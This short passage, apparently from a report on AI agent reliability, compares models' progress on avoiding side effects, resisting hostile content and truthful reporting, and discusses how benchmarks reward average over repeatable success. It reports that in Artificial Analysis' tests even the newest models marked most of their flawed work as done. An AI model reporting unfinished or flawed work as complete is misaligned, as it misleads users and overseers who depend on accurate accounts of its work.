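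Models have improved much more at avoiding side effects and resisting hostile content, but this is poor evidence that scale alone makes them reliable. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to alignment research as well as to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and *Qwen-CUA* describes a model trained specifically for computer use. Models have the weakest record on truthful reporting. In Artificial Analysis' tests, even the newest models marked most of their flawed work as done.

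Benchmarks may have contributed to this, because they have given developers more reason to raise an average than to make success repeatable. That has begun to change. Artificial Analysis now ranks models on AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, by the share they answer correctly on all five attempts. But the main OSWorld leaderboards still rank agents by their average score.
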